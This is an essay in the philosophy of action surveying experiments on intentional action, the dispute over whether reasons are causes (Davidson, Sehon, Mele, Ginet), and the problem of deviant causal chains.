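The killing required the arrow to go down path eight, so the two were equally likely. But if Joan had not wanted to kill Bill, she would have left the lever alone and Bill would have lived. If she had wanted the arrow to go down path three instead, she would have pulled the same lever, and the arrow might still have gone down path eight. Wanting it to go down path eight therefore seems to have made less difference than wanting to kill Bill did.

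The same reasoning should apply to Sally, but people gave almost identical causal ratings for the car and the green ball, even though they rated winning the car as slightly more intentional. Quillien acknowledges that this part of the result does not fit the theory. Sally's low ratings also weaken the evidence from Nadelhoffer's dice game. Most of Nadelhoffer's students said Brown won intentionally, whereas most ratings of Sally's win must have been low.

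In the third study, Liz wants a green gumball. She presses the button for a container of mostly green gumballs, either knowing what the buttons do or guessing. The machine then either works properly or draws by mistake from a container of mostly purple ones. In all four versions she gets a green gumball. The 142 participants whose answers Quillien analysed gave higher ratings for "intentionally" when Liz knew what the buttons did (4.88, against 2.91 when she guessed) and when the machine worked properly (4.65, against 3.14 when it did not).

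Quillien had also predicted that the machine's mistake would matter more when Liz knew what she was doing. If she is guessing, her desire for a green gumball has little influence on which button she presses, so a reliable machine does little to connect the desire to the result. The ratings confirmed this prediction. Of the other ratings, only the causal ones followed the same pattern; ratings of whether Liz knew how to get a green gumball, and of whether pressing the button made one more likely, did not. The result also counts against explaining people's judgements by how much control the agent has, because the mistake happens after Liz has pressed the button, when she no longer has any control.

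Across the three studies, average ratings of causation and intention were almost perfectly correlated (0.98). People might first judge what a desire caused and then infer what was intentional, but the correlation is also compatible with their reasoning in the other direction. Quillien estimates that even if causal judgements come first, they account for only about half of the effect of luck, or somewhat more in the marksman study.

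The theory may also explain the chairman experiment. An earlier version, which Quillien developed with Tamsin German, refers to the agent's *attitude* towards an outcome, and indifference counts as an attitude. If the chairman had cared about the environment, he might have rejected the harmful programme, so his indifference affected the outcome. He would have approved the helpful programme whether he cared or not.

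### What can ordinary judgements settle?

Mele writes that an analysis of intentional action that ignores the shared concept altogether may be about nothing more than a "philosophical fiction". Experiments like these therefore matter to anyone who claims to analyse that concept. If most people sincerely apply "intentionally" to side effects and to successes that involve no skill, an analysis that excludes both does not describe what they mean by the word.

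But people could agree about a case and all be wrong. Knobe says ordinary language is not a "court of final appeal" on whether side effects really are intentional. *Intentional action, folk judgments, and stories* covers only which features of a story lead most people to their verdict, not whether that verdict is mistaken.

The chairman experiment also has little bearing on Wittgenstein's question about what separates raising an arm from the arm merely rising. In both versions, the chairman starts the programme intentionally, from the same desire for profit. On Davidson's view, this makes harming the environment something he did, whether or not he did it intentionally under that description. A causal theorist can explain both decisions in the same way and leave it to psychologists to explain why people describe the side effects differently.

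This is a good reason for Mele to use a narrower notion of intentional action, but Mele and Moser themselves rely on judgements about particular cases, such as that Mike does not intentionally avoid a double six. They need to explain why judgements about Mike should support their theory if ordinary judgements about the chairman do not count against it.

Quillien's results, in which people's judgements about intention follow their judgements about what a desire caused, are evidence that people think of intentional action in causal terms. That is a claim about psychology, so it doesn't directly support causalism. Participants rated sentences such as "The bull's eye was hit because Jake wanted to hit the bull's eye". A teleologist can accept that sentence and say that, in explanations of what people do, "because he wanted to" identifies a goal and not a prior cause. That reading is less natural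 for the gumballs, where a fault in the machine changed people's ratings although Liz's goal stayed the same. But those ratings were about why she *got* a green gumball, and the dispute between causalists and teleologists is about why she pressed the button.

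## Must the reasons that explain an action be among its causes?

Suppose Liz presses a button because she wants a green gumball. Causalists think her desire is one of the causes of her pressing it. Many of the philosophers Davidson opposed in 1963 thought instead that reasons explain actions through a logical connection, according to a review of the collection *Reasons and Causes* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

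### The logical connection argument

A. I. Melden gave a well-known version of their argument in *Free Action* (1961). He took from Hume the idea that a cause and its effect must be logically independent. A spark and an explosion are independent, but wanting to signal a turn and signalling one do not seem to be. A driver who neither wanted nor intended to signal would not count as signalling intentionally. Melden concluded that the desire cannot be a cause of the signalling.

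Davidson replied that this confuses events with descriptions of them. We can describe whatever caused a fire as "the cause of the fire". The sentence "The cause of the fire caused the fire" is then true just because of what its words mean, but it doesn't follow that the fire had no cause. *Functional Explanations* (2014) states the general point that only descriptions can be logically related, while only the things they describe can be causally related. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Annette Baier had found similar problems with Melden's argument in 1962.

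Another version of the argument starts from the fact that giving a reason often redescribes an action. If we learn that a driver raised his arm to signal, we learn that raising it was a case of signalling. There seems to be only one event with two descriptions, and an event cannot cause itself. *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"* (Speaks 2004) replies that we can also redescribe a patient's pain as the event that the dentist's drilling caused, but this doesn't make the pain and the drilling the same event.

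Desires might be causes and still explain very little. If wanting to light a room just meant being disposed to do whatever one thinks will light it, citing the desire would be like saying that sugar dissolved because it is soluble. Davidson pointed out that solubility is defined by a single test, whereas desires are also evident in feelings and in actions for which they are not reasons.

H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré raised a different objection, that causes involve general laws and explanations by reasons do not. If a man hands over his wallet because someone threatened him, it does not follow that he would do so again in the same circumstances. Davidson answered that when one event causes another, some law must cover the two events, but it need not use our descriptions of them. Suppose that a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's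 *Tribune*. Nobody should look for a law about events reported on those pages. The laws that cover actions may likewise be neurological or physical and make no reference to desires.

If these replies succeed, reasons can be causes. Davidson needed a further argument to show that they are.

### Davidson's challenge

People can have a reason to do something, and do it, but not for that reason. Mele's example is Al, who mows his lawn one morning. He wants to mow it this week, and this morning suits his schedule. He also wants to get back at his neighbour, who recently woke him by mowing at dawn. Both desires make sense of his mowing, but he mows for only one of these reasons. What makes it true that he mows for that reason and not the other?

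Davidson's answer is that the reason Al acts on is the one that causes him to mow. This argument is so important to causalism that Kietzmann (2022), in *Anscombe's and von Wright's non-causalist response to Davidson's challenge*, calls it Davidson's "master argument". Fritts, in *Reasons Explanations (of Actions) as Structural Explanations*, sets it out roughly as follows:

1. People may have reasons that would justify an action without acting for those reasons.
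2. To explain an action, then, we need something more than a reason that justifies it, to connect the agent's reasons with what the agent actually does.
3. A causal connection is the best candidate for this further link.
4. So causes are the best candidates for the reasons that explain actions.

The third step makes this an argument to the best explanation, which an equally good non-causal explanation would undermine, so philosophers treat the argument as a challenge to anti-causalists.

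Al's reason may not be the one he would give if asked, because people can be wrong about why they acted. Davidson imagines someone who poisons Charles, wanting to save him pain and also wanting him out of the way. The poisoner may sincerely cite the kinder motive when the other one led to the poisoning.

Mele defends the causal answer in *Aspects of Agency*. According to Pereboom's review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Mele's main point is that opponents of causalism have no adequate account of the reason for which someone acts. Slightly simplified, Mele's own version of causalism is:

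> Necessarily, any adequate explanation of an individual's intentional action cites a belief, desire or intention that was a cause of the action.

A single adequate explanation that cites no such cause would refute this claim. Everyday explanations often seem to cite none. For example, "Josephine went upstairs to get her shoes" mentions no belief, desire or intention. Mele can say that the speaker has left one unstated, like the gardener who says only that she is weeding because she wants a beautiful lawn.

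Capraru, in *Why are people often rational?*, separates three claims that Davidson ran together:

- Basic causalism: the reasons for which people act are among the causes of their actions.
- Essential causalism: being a cause of the action is what makes a reason the one the person acted on.
- Conceptual causalism: the idea of a cause is part of the idea of acting for a reason.

The basic claim could be true without the essential one. Al's wish to use a free morning might help to cause his mowing, even if something other than that causal role makes it his reason for mowing. Davidson's question about what makes one of Al's two reasons the one he acts on is directly about the essential claim.

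### Explaining actions by their goals

Teleologists answer that Al's reason depends on the goal toward which he directed his mowing. His reason was convenience if he mowed in order to use a free morning, and revenge if he mowed in order to annoy his neighbour. Wilson proposed that the relation "was for the purpose of satisfying" could replace causation as the link between an action and the desire that explains it.

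Speaks points out that Davidson could accept this and then explain "for the purpose of" in causal terms. On that account, Al mows for the purpose of revenge if his desire for revenge causes the mowing in the right way. But Wilson also holds that the intention with which people act is about their particular action. The beliefs and desires in Davidson's account are about kinds of action, such as mowing on a free morning, so something has to connect them to this mowing. An intention that is already about this mowing may not need a further connection.

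Wilson's view requires every intentional action to have an objective, so it has difficulty with actions done for their own sake. Speaks mentions arational actions, such as a woman gouging out the eyes in a photograph of Joan. It is hard to say what she is trying to achieve.

G. F. Schueler, another teleologist, questions the role of desires. In one sense of "want", people often do things they do not want to do, such as going to a dull meeting out of duty. In a second sense, anyone who goes to the meeting on purpose wants to go. Schueler argues that when we say people want to do something in this second sense, we mean only that they have a purpose in doing it. We do not identify a mental state that makes them do it. A causalist can agree that a purpose, such as getting a school's roof repaired, is not a mental state. But *having* that purpose seems to be a fact about someone's mind, and it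 could be a cause even if the purpose itself could not.

Sehon develops teleologism most fully. In *Teleology and Degrees of Freedom*, he holds that when we explain why Josephine went upstairs, we are saying what her behaviour was aimed at, not what led to it. On this view, even when we mention a mental state, we do so to identify the goal and perhaps to say why it mattered to the person.

Sehon thinks we find the goal of a person's behaviour by looking for the account that makes them as rational as possible. The behaviour should be a suitable way of reaching the goal, and the goal should be worth something to the person. Suppose Josephine goes upstairs when a friend is waiting for her outside and her father has just told her that her shoes are upstairs. It makes sense that she is going to get them. Observation alone could not rule out that she went upstairs to get to France or to become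 Pope, if we were willing to credit her with strange enough beliefs, but she would then be much less rational. If she comes back with a toy and says she did not hear her father, we revise the explanation and say she went to get the toy.

Löhrer (2016), in *Actions, Reason Explanations, and Values*, defends a similar view and shows that a single action cannot be interpreted by itself. For example, Sally presses the cancel key on her laptop and deletes a philosophy paper that is due immediately. Pressing that key was an excellent way to delete the paper, but her acquaintances know that the paper mattered to her and that she isn't impulsive. She makes more sense overall if she thought she was saving it.

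This method seems to give the wrong answer when someone acts on the worse of two reasons. If using a free morning is a more worthwhile goal than revenge, an interpreter who wants to make Al as rational as possible will favour convenience, even if Al's real goal was revenge. Capraru makes a similar objection to Julia Tanney and Giuseppina D'Oro, who hold that the explanatory reason is the one that makes most sense of the action. On their view, Capraru argues, people would always act for the best of their reasons, which would leave little room for weakness of will. Sehon can reply that an interpreter has to make sense of everything Al does and of what he would do in other circumstances. If Al would have got up at five to mow on a much less convenient day, convenience is probably not his goal.

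### Do the counterfactuals need causes?

Teleologists therefore rely heavily on counterfactuals, claims about what would have happened if things had been different. In an example the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Löhrer and Sehon, Mary might have eaten asparagus because it was delicious or because it was healthy. If she would still have eaten it if it weren't delicious, but not if it were unhealthy, then health was her reason.

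This simple test fails when people have backup reasons. Capraru describes a shopper who goes to the supermarket because avocados are discounted on Thursdays. The shopper is also running out of Greek yogurt but has not thought about it. The discount is the reason for the trip, but without it the shopper would have checked a shopping list, noticed the yogurt and gone anyway.

Capraru uses this case against Fritts, who holds that we explain an action by showing how it belongs to a larger activity. On this view, someone cracks eggs because they are making omelettes, and making omelettes is itself the reason. Fritts uses counterfactuals to distinguish the reasons people act on from other reasons they have, so the case threatens this non-causal answer too.

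Sehon has a more discriminating test, which is to ask what the person would have done if reaching the goal had required different behaviour. The shopper would have gone to the market across the road if the discounted avocados had been there, but would still have gone to the supermarket if the yogurt had been across the road instead. This gives the right answer, but we can now ask why the shopper's movements would have followed the avocados and not the yogurt. Causalists can simply answer that the desire for avocados was producing the movements and the need for yogurt was not.

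Sehon accepts that something must make such counterfactuals true, but says it is the teleological fact that the shopper was directing the trip at buying avocados. A reviewer of Sehon's 2016 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews questions this with the case of Joe, who turns up his radio either to annoy his wife or to scare the cat. If Joe would have turned it up even with his wife out, that might suggest he was trying to scare the cat, but it is also consistent with his wanting to annoy his wife. The reviewer suggests that what Joe would have done depends on which reasons he had, not on which goal he was pursuing. Sehon could reply that we need many counterfactuals together to identify Joe's goal, so no single one has to do so.

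Löhrer argues that causalists and teleologists have reached a stalemate. If they are asked what makes convenience Al's reason for mowing, causalists cite a causal fact and teleologists cite a teleological one. Without independent evidence, neither side can use Davidson's challenge to refute the other. Löhrer adds that causalists cannot observe which desire caused the mowing and must infer it from the same evidence that teleologists use.

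This last point does little damage to causalism, because Davidson's challenge is to explain what makes something Al's reason, not how we find out. A doctor may have to work out from a patient's symptoms which of two infections is causing a fever, but one of them is still the cause.

Causalism also has the advantage of being more economical in this stalemate. Both sides already accept that causes explain why bridges collapse and windows break, and causalists use the same relation to explain why Al mows. Teleologists add a relation that applies to almost nothing except actions. Löhrer admits that causalism has this advantage, but thinks that it cannot explain everything teleological explanations do, partly because no one has said in purely causal terms what "in the right way" means. If that is correct, teleologists have a good reason to add the extra relation.

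### Norm and the Martians

Suppose Scott intends to pour coffee over his laptop, but before he can, someone bumps his elbow and the coffee spills onto it. This is what he had planned, but he has not acted. In *Free Will and Action Explanation*, a review of Sehon's book of the same name, Simkulet uses a case like this to argue that a movement's cause can determine whether it is an action. Sehon can answer as he does about blushing. His blushing is not directed at a goal, even if he values having a red face, because he would have blushed just the same if he had not valued it. Likewise, the coffee would have spilled even if Scott had wanted it to stay in the cup.

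That answer is not available in Mele's case of Norm, who is about to climb a ladder to fetch his hat from the roof. Martians read his intention in his mind, paralyse his body and move his muscles and joints with electrical jolts, so that his body climbs the ladder just as he meant to. If they detect any sign that he is about to change his mind, they give up control and he returns to normal.

Mele uses the case against the claim that someone is acting in pursuit of a goal if, roughly, they have the goal, their behaviour suits it, and their behaviour would have been suitably different if the goal had required something else. None of these conditions mentions causes. Mele was originally responding to a proposal of Wilson's, but Sehon accepts a condition of this kind too. Norm seems to meet the conditions. He wants his hat, and climbing the ladder is a good way to get it. If he had thought the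 hat was in the garage, he would have intended to go there, and the Martians could have moved his body accordingly. But Mele thinks Norm is not climbing the ladder, because the Martians are moving him up it.

In his 2016 book, Sehon replies that Norm *is* acting. He asks us to suppose that Norm was about to squeeze a trigger and kill someone when the Martians took over. Sehon thinks we would hold Norm fully responsible, and he takes this as evidence that Norm acted. The reviewer answers that we would hold Norm responsible for the squeezing only if we already thought that he did it. We could also blame him for being about to commit murder without deciding who moved his finger.

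Sehon's other argument is more persuasive. It imagines that Jane's right index finger is paralysed and doctors install a device in it that can move it in all the ways she used to. A second device, in her brain, detects when she is about to move the finger and signals a computer, which makes the finger move just as she planned. Sehon says we would treat what she does with this finger no differently from her other actions. The reviewer disagrees and describes Jaya, who has a similar device for her whole body. When Jaya intends to raise her hand, the computer raises it, and the reviewer thinks all she does is form the intention.

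Here Sehon's judgement seems better. People with paralysis have used brain implants to control robotic arms, and it is natural to say that they pick up a cup. Jane's equipment does the work of a damaged nerve. But the Martians are not much like a nerve, because they decide for themselves whether to move Norm. Someone could therefore agree with Sehon about Jane and with Mele about Norm. Jane and Norm both have goals that fit their movements, so the difference between the two cases is causal: their intentions lead to those movements in different ways.

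The reviewer had also suggested a version in which the Martians take over before Norm has any desire or intention to climb the ladder. Sehon agrees that Norm is not acting in this version, but denies that teleologism implies he is. Norm would be baffled to find his body climbing a ladder, and we could not make sense of his bafflement if climbing it were his goal. The reviewer replies that our own purposeful behaviour can surprise us, and gives the example of being deep in thought about Sehon's book and then amazed to be standing by the stove, although the smell of freshly baked cookies makes the walk to the kitchen intelligible.

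In a third version, Norm wants to climb the ladder and also wants to clean the garage. The Martians start moving him up the ladder before he forms an intention to climb, though he would soon have formed one. If Sehon counts Norm as acting in the original case, it is hard to see why he would not do so here, since Norm has the relevant goal. But the Martians do to Norm's body exactly what they did in the second version, in which Sehon agrees that Norm does not act. It would be odd if adding a desire were enough to make the climb his action. A causalist who thinks that intentional actions need intentions among their causes can say that Norm does not act in the second or third version, because he has no intention to climb.

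In 2019 Mele again defended the original case as a successful counterexample, despite Sehon's arguments. If Norm is not acting, then someone can have a goal and move in ways that suit it without acting in pursuit of it. The third version makes this conclusion harder for Sehon to avoid.

It doesn't follow that causalism is true. In the original case, Norm's intention *is* among the causes of his movements, because the Martians read it and move him accordingly. The simplest causal theory therefore also implies that he is acting, and a causalist has to explain why an intention that works through the Martians doesn't cause his movements in the right way. A teleologist might instead require that nobody else be moving the person's body. Outside interference could then stop a movement from being an action, but goals would still explain the actions people do perform.

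Norm's case also does not answer the question of why Al acts. Norm has one reason for going up the ladder, and the dispute is about whether he is acting at all, which is not in doubt for Al.

### Ginet and accompanying intentions

Carl Ginet answers Davidson's challenge without treating goal-direction as a basic feature of the world. As Capraru explains, Ginet thinks an intention that accompanies the action identifies the person's reason, whether or not the intention helps cause the action. In Capraru's example, Amelie could go to Chicago to see Carol or to see Steve. If, as she travels, she intends to see Carol by making this trip, seeing Carol is her reason for going. Ginet defends this account only for free actions and is willing to allow that reasons cause unfree ones.

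Capraru finds the answer plausible and easier to accept than Wilson's or Sehon's, because it uses only intentions, which most causalists believe in anyway. It also deals well with backup reasons, because the shopper intends to buy avocados by going to the supermarket and has no intention concerning yogurt, whatever might have happened without the discount.

The case of Charles's poisoner is harder for Ginet to explain. Suppose she gives him the poison intending to end his pain, and would be horrified to learn that her wish to be rid of him made her do it. If an accompanying intention is enough to make something her reason, then her reason was to spare him pain, and she cannot be wrong about it in the way Davidson describes. Ginet could say that she only believes she has this intention, and really intends to be rid of him. But he would then need to explain what makes that her real intention,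 and a tempting answer is that it led her to act.

An accompanying intention can also seem too detached from the action to explain it. If Amelie's intention to see Carol had no effect on whether she packed, bought a ticket or boarded the plane, we could learn from it what she hoped to get out of the trip but not why she went. Someone who already accepts Ginet's view will disagree, since on that view saying what she intends by the trip is saying why she is making it.

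### If the reason is a fact

Some philosophers raise a different objection to the causal view, that the reasons for which people act are usually facts, not mental states. Alvarez says this of the gardener who waters her plants at dusk. When the gardener considers when to water, she thinks about the sun and the soil, not her own beliefs. Hieronymi (2011), in *Reasons for Action*, argues that Davidson's account has made it hard to understand how an agent's own reasons for acting belong in the explanation of the action.

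This also creates a problem for Mele's formulation of causalism. "Because water evaporates quickly in the sun" seems an adequate explanation, but it cites no belief, desire or intention.

Davidson could reply with another of his examples, in which your stepping on my toes explains why I step on yours only if I believe that you stepped on mine. My belief explains what I do even if it is false. A gardener who was wrong about evaporation would also water at dusk, but no fact about evaporation could be her reason. So the explanation seems to need the gardener's belief, whether or not that belief is her reason. If "cites" in Mele's formulation covers what an explanation implies as well as what it states, the gardener is not a counterexample.

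Treating reasons as facts does not answer Davidson's challenge either. Suppose the gardener also knows that a friend walks past at dusk. Both facts count in favour of watering then, but she might be watering for only one of these reasons. We still need to know what makes one fact her reason and not the other. Causalists can say that her reason is the fact that led her, through her belief in it, to pick up the watering can.

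So causalists can accept that reasons are facts and still keep their answer to Davidson's challenge. Queloz (2018) similarly tries to reconcile the view that reasons cannot be causes with the view that explanations of intentional action must be causal.

### Why do people so often do what they have reason to do?

Capraru thinks that Ginet, Wilson and Sehon have all given plausible answers to Davidson's challenge, but defends causalism with a different argument. People do what they have reason to do much more often than we would expect by chance. If we know what they want and believe, we can often predict what they will do. This is easy to explain if their reasons tend to cause their actions, but it looks like an enormous coincidence if their reasons have no influence on what they do.

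Wilson answered a related question by saying it is a fundamental fact about agency that people will not even try to do something unless they have an objective it might promote. Capraru replies that this does not explain why people would often have done something else if they had had strong enough reasons to. They would not always have done so, as procrastination shows, and we can sometimes explain why. In Capraru's example, a tired person eats a whole pie meant for the evening's guests, but eats sensibly again after a good night's sleep. If sleep helps to explain why people act rationally, then their acting rationally is not a fundamental fact.

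Sehon seems willing to accept that some facts of this kind have no explanation. Stoutland (2007) quotes his statement that the reliability of everyday psychological principles is "a brute, irreducible fact with no further explanation". Sehon does not deny that each action has causes, but he argues that the physical causes of different rational actions need not have anything in common, so physical science will not provide a single causal account of them all.

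Capraru replies that the common account might come from cognitive science, not physics. Biologists use natural selection to explain why so many traits help organisms survive, although natural selection has no single description in the language of physics. They do not conclude that adaptation is a basic feature of the world.

An anti-causalist could instead say that intentions cause actions, and that people form their intentions in light of their reasons. But we can then ask why people's intentions fit their reasons so well. If this is because their reasons cause their intentions, then their reasons are also indirect causes of their actions.

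This argument gives good support to basic causalism, the claim that people's reasons are among the causes of what they do. It is less effective against a teleologist who accepts that claim but denies that causation is what makes something a person's reason. Capraru argues that such a teleologist must explain why the non-causal relation always accompanies the causal one. One possible explanation is that someone counts as pursuing a goal only if having that goal influences what they do. If so, Al's wish to use his free morning must have helped to get him out of the house with the mower, but that influence may not be all that makes the wish his reason for mowing.

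## What if an intention causes the intended result in the wrong way?

A man shoots at someone he wants to kill and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. In 1973, Davidson discussed this example, which Daniel Bennett had invented. In the same essay he described a climber who is holding another man on a rope and wants to get rid of the burden and the risk. The climber knows that he could do this by loosening his grip, and the thought so unnerves him that he loses his grip.

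Each man's desire and belief cause the death he wanted, but neither man kills intentionally. The causal theory excludes such flukes by requiring the right mental states to cause an action "in the right way". Unless causalists can say what this phrase means, it only names the problem. The case of Norm, whose intention moves his body by way of the Martians, raised the same difficulty for causalists, but no outsider interferes in these two killings.

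The gunman aimed and pulled the trigger intentionally, and events departed from his plan only afterwards, so his case is one of consequential deviance. The climber's case is one of basic deviance, because he did nothing intentionally in losing his grip. By Davidson's test, losing it was therefore not an action.

The surface of the body does not mark the line between the two kinds, as Keil shows in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?* with an example of Ralf Stoecker's. A man who feels sick injects himself with a useless drug. He is so clumsy that the pain of the needle makes him vomit, and this cures his nausea. The causal chain deviates inside his body, but he did give himself an injection, so his case belongs with the gunman's.

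### How closely must events match the plan?

The gunman planned to kill his victim with a bullet, but no bullet hit anyone. An obvious remedy for consequential deviance, which Mele and Moser adopt, is to require that the result come about roughly as the agent planned. It also works for Roderick Chisholm's example, in which a nephew who wants to kill his uncle drives recklessly and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. In 1968 Jerome Shaffer proposed that people who need a means to an end bring about the end intentionally only if they also bring about the means intentionally. The nephew fails this condition because he did not run the pedestrian over as a means to anything.

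The word "roughly" is the problem because, as Keil points out, hardly anything happens exactly as planned. Suppose a footballer shoots and the goalkeeper gets a hand to the ball, but it still goes in, slightly off its original path. Carl Ginet thinks she scored intentionally, and Keil agrees. The footballer who slips and scores off her knee did not score intentionally. Both goals depart from the plan, so we need to know which departures matter. Ginet says the agent must not be too lucky, which leaves open how much luck is too much.

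Christoph Lumer's more definite test is whether the agent would have gone ahead in the same way if she had known about the complication beforehand. The footballer presumably would have. But the test gives the wrong answer about the gunman if all he cares about is that his victim dies. He might still have fired if he had known that his shot would miss but start a fatal stampede. Keil would say that a gunman who knew this would have had a different plan. That is true, but Lumer's test depends only on what the gunman would have done.

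Bernstein (2018), in *Deviant Causation and the Law*, distinguishes two ways events can depart from a plan. The process can be of a different kind, as when trampling animals kill the victim instead of a bullet. The outcome can also be different. If Jane plans to kill Jacintha with slow poison in her toothpaste, but Jacintha chokes to death on the toothpaste, she dies a different sort of death from the one Jane intended.

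Even a close resemblance in both respects is not enough. In another of Bernstein's cases, an assassin shoots and misses, and the noise wakes a second assassin, sent by a different agency to kill the same victim. The second assassin shoots the victim dead. The victim dies much as the first assassin planned, but Bernstein thinks the first assassin should be guilty only of an attempt. According to Bernstein, criminal law does not settle how close the match has to be.

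Plans also leave out most of what happens. Keil compares them to novels. Flaubert never tells us whether Emma Bovary has a mole on her right shoulder, so there is no fact of the matter. The gunman's plan likewise included nothing about pigs, and Keil infers that, strictly speaking, the stampede did not conflict with any part of it. This seems wrong, since someone who takes aim surely plans to hit. The inference is more plausible when a bullet bounces off a rock and then hits the victim in the head, because the bullet still hits him as planned.

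Keil concludes that we can identify a deviation only afterwards, when agents can fill in the gaps and say "I didn't mean to do it like that." He thinks this is a problem for causalists because they can appeal only to the states people were in before they acted. But he also thinks that a fact about the gunman at the time makes his later answer true, namely what he would have said if someone had described the complication to him in advance. Causalists can appeal to that fact too, because it can help determine what counts as going to plan without being one of the causes of the shot.

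Di Nucci objects that we would have to keep filling in the plan forever. Suppose the gunman intends to hit his victim in the chest and does, but she is wearing a bulletproof vest, and the impact knocks her onto a sharp knife, which kills her. We could add to his plan that the bullet itself should kill her, but then someone could invent a new case to fit the new plan, and so on until the plan was too detailed for anyone to have had it. Di Nucci also complains that adding such details replaces the original intention with another one, but this complaint is weaker, because a short report of an intention often leaves out much of the plan.

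In Di Nucci's best case, Ian shoots at Jen, and the bullet follows exactly the path he planned, but only because an invisible superhero takes hold of it halfway and steers it. Di Nucci thinks that Ian does not kill Jen intentionally, or even kill her at all, because he does not control the bullet. Mele and Moser could accept this verdict, since they require suitable control as well as a suitable plan. But if the verdict is right, even an exact match with the plan is only part of the remedy.

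### An intention that unnerves

The climber has also lost control, and appealing to plans helps even less in his case. If he planned simply to loosen his grip, then his grip loosened as planned. Stoecker notes that the climber had no expectations about what would cause the loosening, so he had no false expectations about it.

Many causalists since Davidson have replaced desires and beliefs with intentions, but this doesn't rule out the climber's case either. We need only suppose that he has just formed the intention to let go when his nerves fail him. In an example of Mele's, a philosopher intends to distract his commentator by knocking over a glass of water. The intention upsets him so much that his hand shakes uncontrollably and knocks the glass to the floor.

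Paul (2011), in *Deviant Formal Causation*, gives a general method for constructing cases like these. One starts with an intention that causes an involuntary bodily response, then sets up the case so that the response happens to be just what the person intended. Anyone who proposes a solution to basic deviance has to say which feature of these cases makes the movement unintentional.

### Leaving no gap

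The climber's intention makes him nervous, and his nervousness loosens his grip. One remedy is to rule out intermediate steps like this nervousness. In 1984 Myles Brand required that nothing come between the intention and the start of the physical process that produces the movement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mele proposed in 1992 that forming the intention must be the proximate cause of what the person does. The climber's intention is only a remote cause of his loosened grip, because his nervousness comes in between.

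Taken strictly, this requirement excludes too much. Keil observes that a gap in space and time normally separates a mental event from a movement, even when the movement is intentional. Brand therefore has to say what must not happen during the gap. John Bishop also doubts that the idea of a proximate cause makes any more sense than that of neighbouring points on a line.

The requirement also excludes too little. In one version of the climber's story, which Mele discussed in 2003, the intention at first works normally. Motor signals reach the climber's muscles and his fingers start to move. Their movement unnerves him, and he loses his grip. Nothing comes between his intention and the start of the movement, but he still does not drop his partner intentionally. According to Mele, this is because what his fingers do next does not directly continue what they were doing. If this is right, whether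 he acts intentionally depends on how the movement continues as well as how it begins.

### Would he have moved differently?

Bishop and Christopher Peacocke look instead at how the movement depends on the content of the intention. For Bishop, people control a movement if, over a wide enough range of cases, a different intention would have led them to move in a correspondingly different way. The climber fails this test because his nerves would have had the same effect if he had intended to let go slowly, or with only his left hand. The test can also cover how he responds to his surroundings. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, he would not have released the rope any differently if it had turned out to be sticky.

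Peacocke's 1979 version requires a one-to-one correlation between what a person intends and what the person does. Shepherd discusses two cases that Erasmus Mayr raises against it. In the first, from Sehon, a baseball pitcher tries to move his arm at 70 miles an hour and succeeds. He moves it intentionally, even though his control is not very fine and his arm might well have moved at exactly the same speed if he had intended 69 or 71.

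Mayr's other case concerns two men who intend to wiggle their ears. One can do it, but only in one way, so he cannot wiggle them faster or slower. The other cannot do it at all, but on this occasion his intention makes his ears wiggle by a fluke. Neither man's ears would have moved without the intention, and neither would have wiggled them differently if he had intended to. A test of sensitivity must therefore count both men as acting or neither. Loosening the correlation solves the problem of the pitcher but does not help distinguish the ear-wigglers.

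In some cases, a movement also depends on the intention in the required way, but the agent still seems not to be acting. The Martians would have moved Norm differently if he had intended something different, so Peacocke adds that the causal chain must not run through another person's intentions.

Markus Schlosser suggested a related condition in 2007, that an intention must cause the movement because of its content, meaning what the person intends to do. Schlosser argued that nervousness has no content, so when it loosens the climber's grip, the loosening is not a response to what he intended. Torbjörn Tännsjö objected that when people kick a ball, many of their leg movements are also not responses to the content of their wish to kick it. A causalist can answer that those small movements are not intentional.

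Di Nucci questions an earlier step in Schlosser's argument, where Schlosser infers from nervousness having no content that the content of the intention did not cause the climber to loosen his grip. Di Nucci is right to question this step, because what the climber intends to do is what makes him nervous. If the climber had intended to scratch his nose, he would have stayed calm and held on.

### Guidance while the movement lasts

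Kieran Setiya holds that when someone intentionally does something basic, such as raising an arm, the desire to do it causes the movement and then continues to guide it towards its object. Frankfurt had already made guidance central in 1978, but he also denied that an action's causal history matters at all. On Setiya's view, the climber does not let go intentionally because, once nervousness controls his hands, his desire is not guiding them. This also explains Mele's harder version of the story, because the guidance stops partway through.

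Some intentional movements seem too quick for guidance of this kind. Someone who flicks a crumb off a table has no time to correct the flick once it has begun. Keil makes a similar point about the effects of an action, remarking that a gunman can do nothing to keep his intention effective once the bullet has left the gun. Setiya's condition concerns only basic actions, so it need not cover the bullet, but it must cover the flick. One could say that the desire guides the flick by setting its force and direction in advance. But then "guiding" the movement means almost the same as causing it "in the right way", the phrase that guidance was meant to explain.

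Bishop insists that a causal analysis of action must not mention actions or exercises of control, because these are what it is meant to explain. If "the desire guides the movement" only means that the person guides it, the analysis explains one thing people do by citing another.

Di Nucci thinks that causalists are not entitled to appeal to control. He takes causalism to be the claim that an action is intentional if the right mental states cause it, and that claim is false if control is also necessary. But only the simplest causal theory makes that claim. Controlling a movement by keeping it on course is itself a causal process, and a causalist can require it.

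Barry (2009), in *Intentional Action, Deviance, and Causation*, argues that control is harder for anti-causalists to explain than for causalists. Someone in control of a movement can adjust it when events depart from the plan. It is hard to see how they could do this if their goals and intentions had no causal effect on what their body did.

### Could he do it again?

Frankie has never hit a home run. Facing the pitcher, he whispers "Just believe, Frankie!", shuts his eyes and swings, and the ball lands just beyond the fence. His intention to hit a home run led him to hit one. But if the pitch had been slightly faster or higher, or his muscles slightly more tired, he would almost certainly have missed. Shepherd uses this case to introduce his account, on which having control means being able to carry out a plan repeatedly and in varied circumstances.

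His account of non-deviant causation applies this idea to a single occasion. Put more simply than in the original, behaviour on some occasion is non-deviant if and only if:

1. the person's plan is among its causes;
2. it matches the plan to a degree that is fairly normal for that person in circumstances like these;
3. the causal route that produced it is one that, when taken in circumstances like these, leads to that degree of success often enough.

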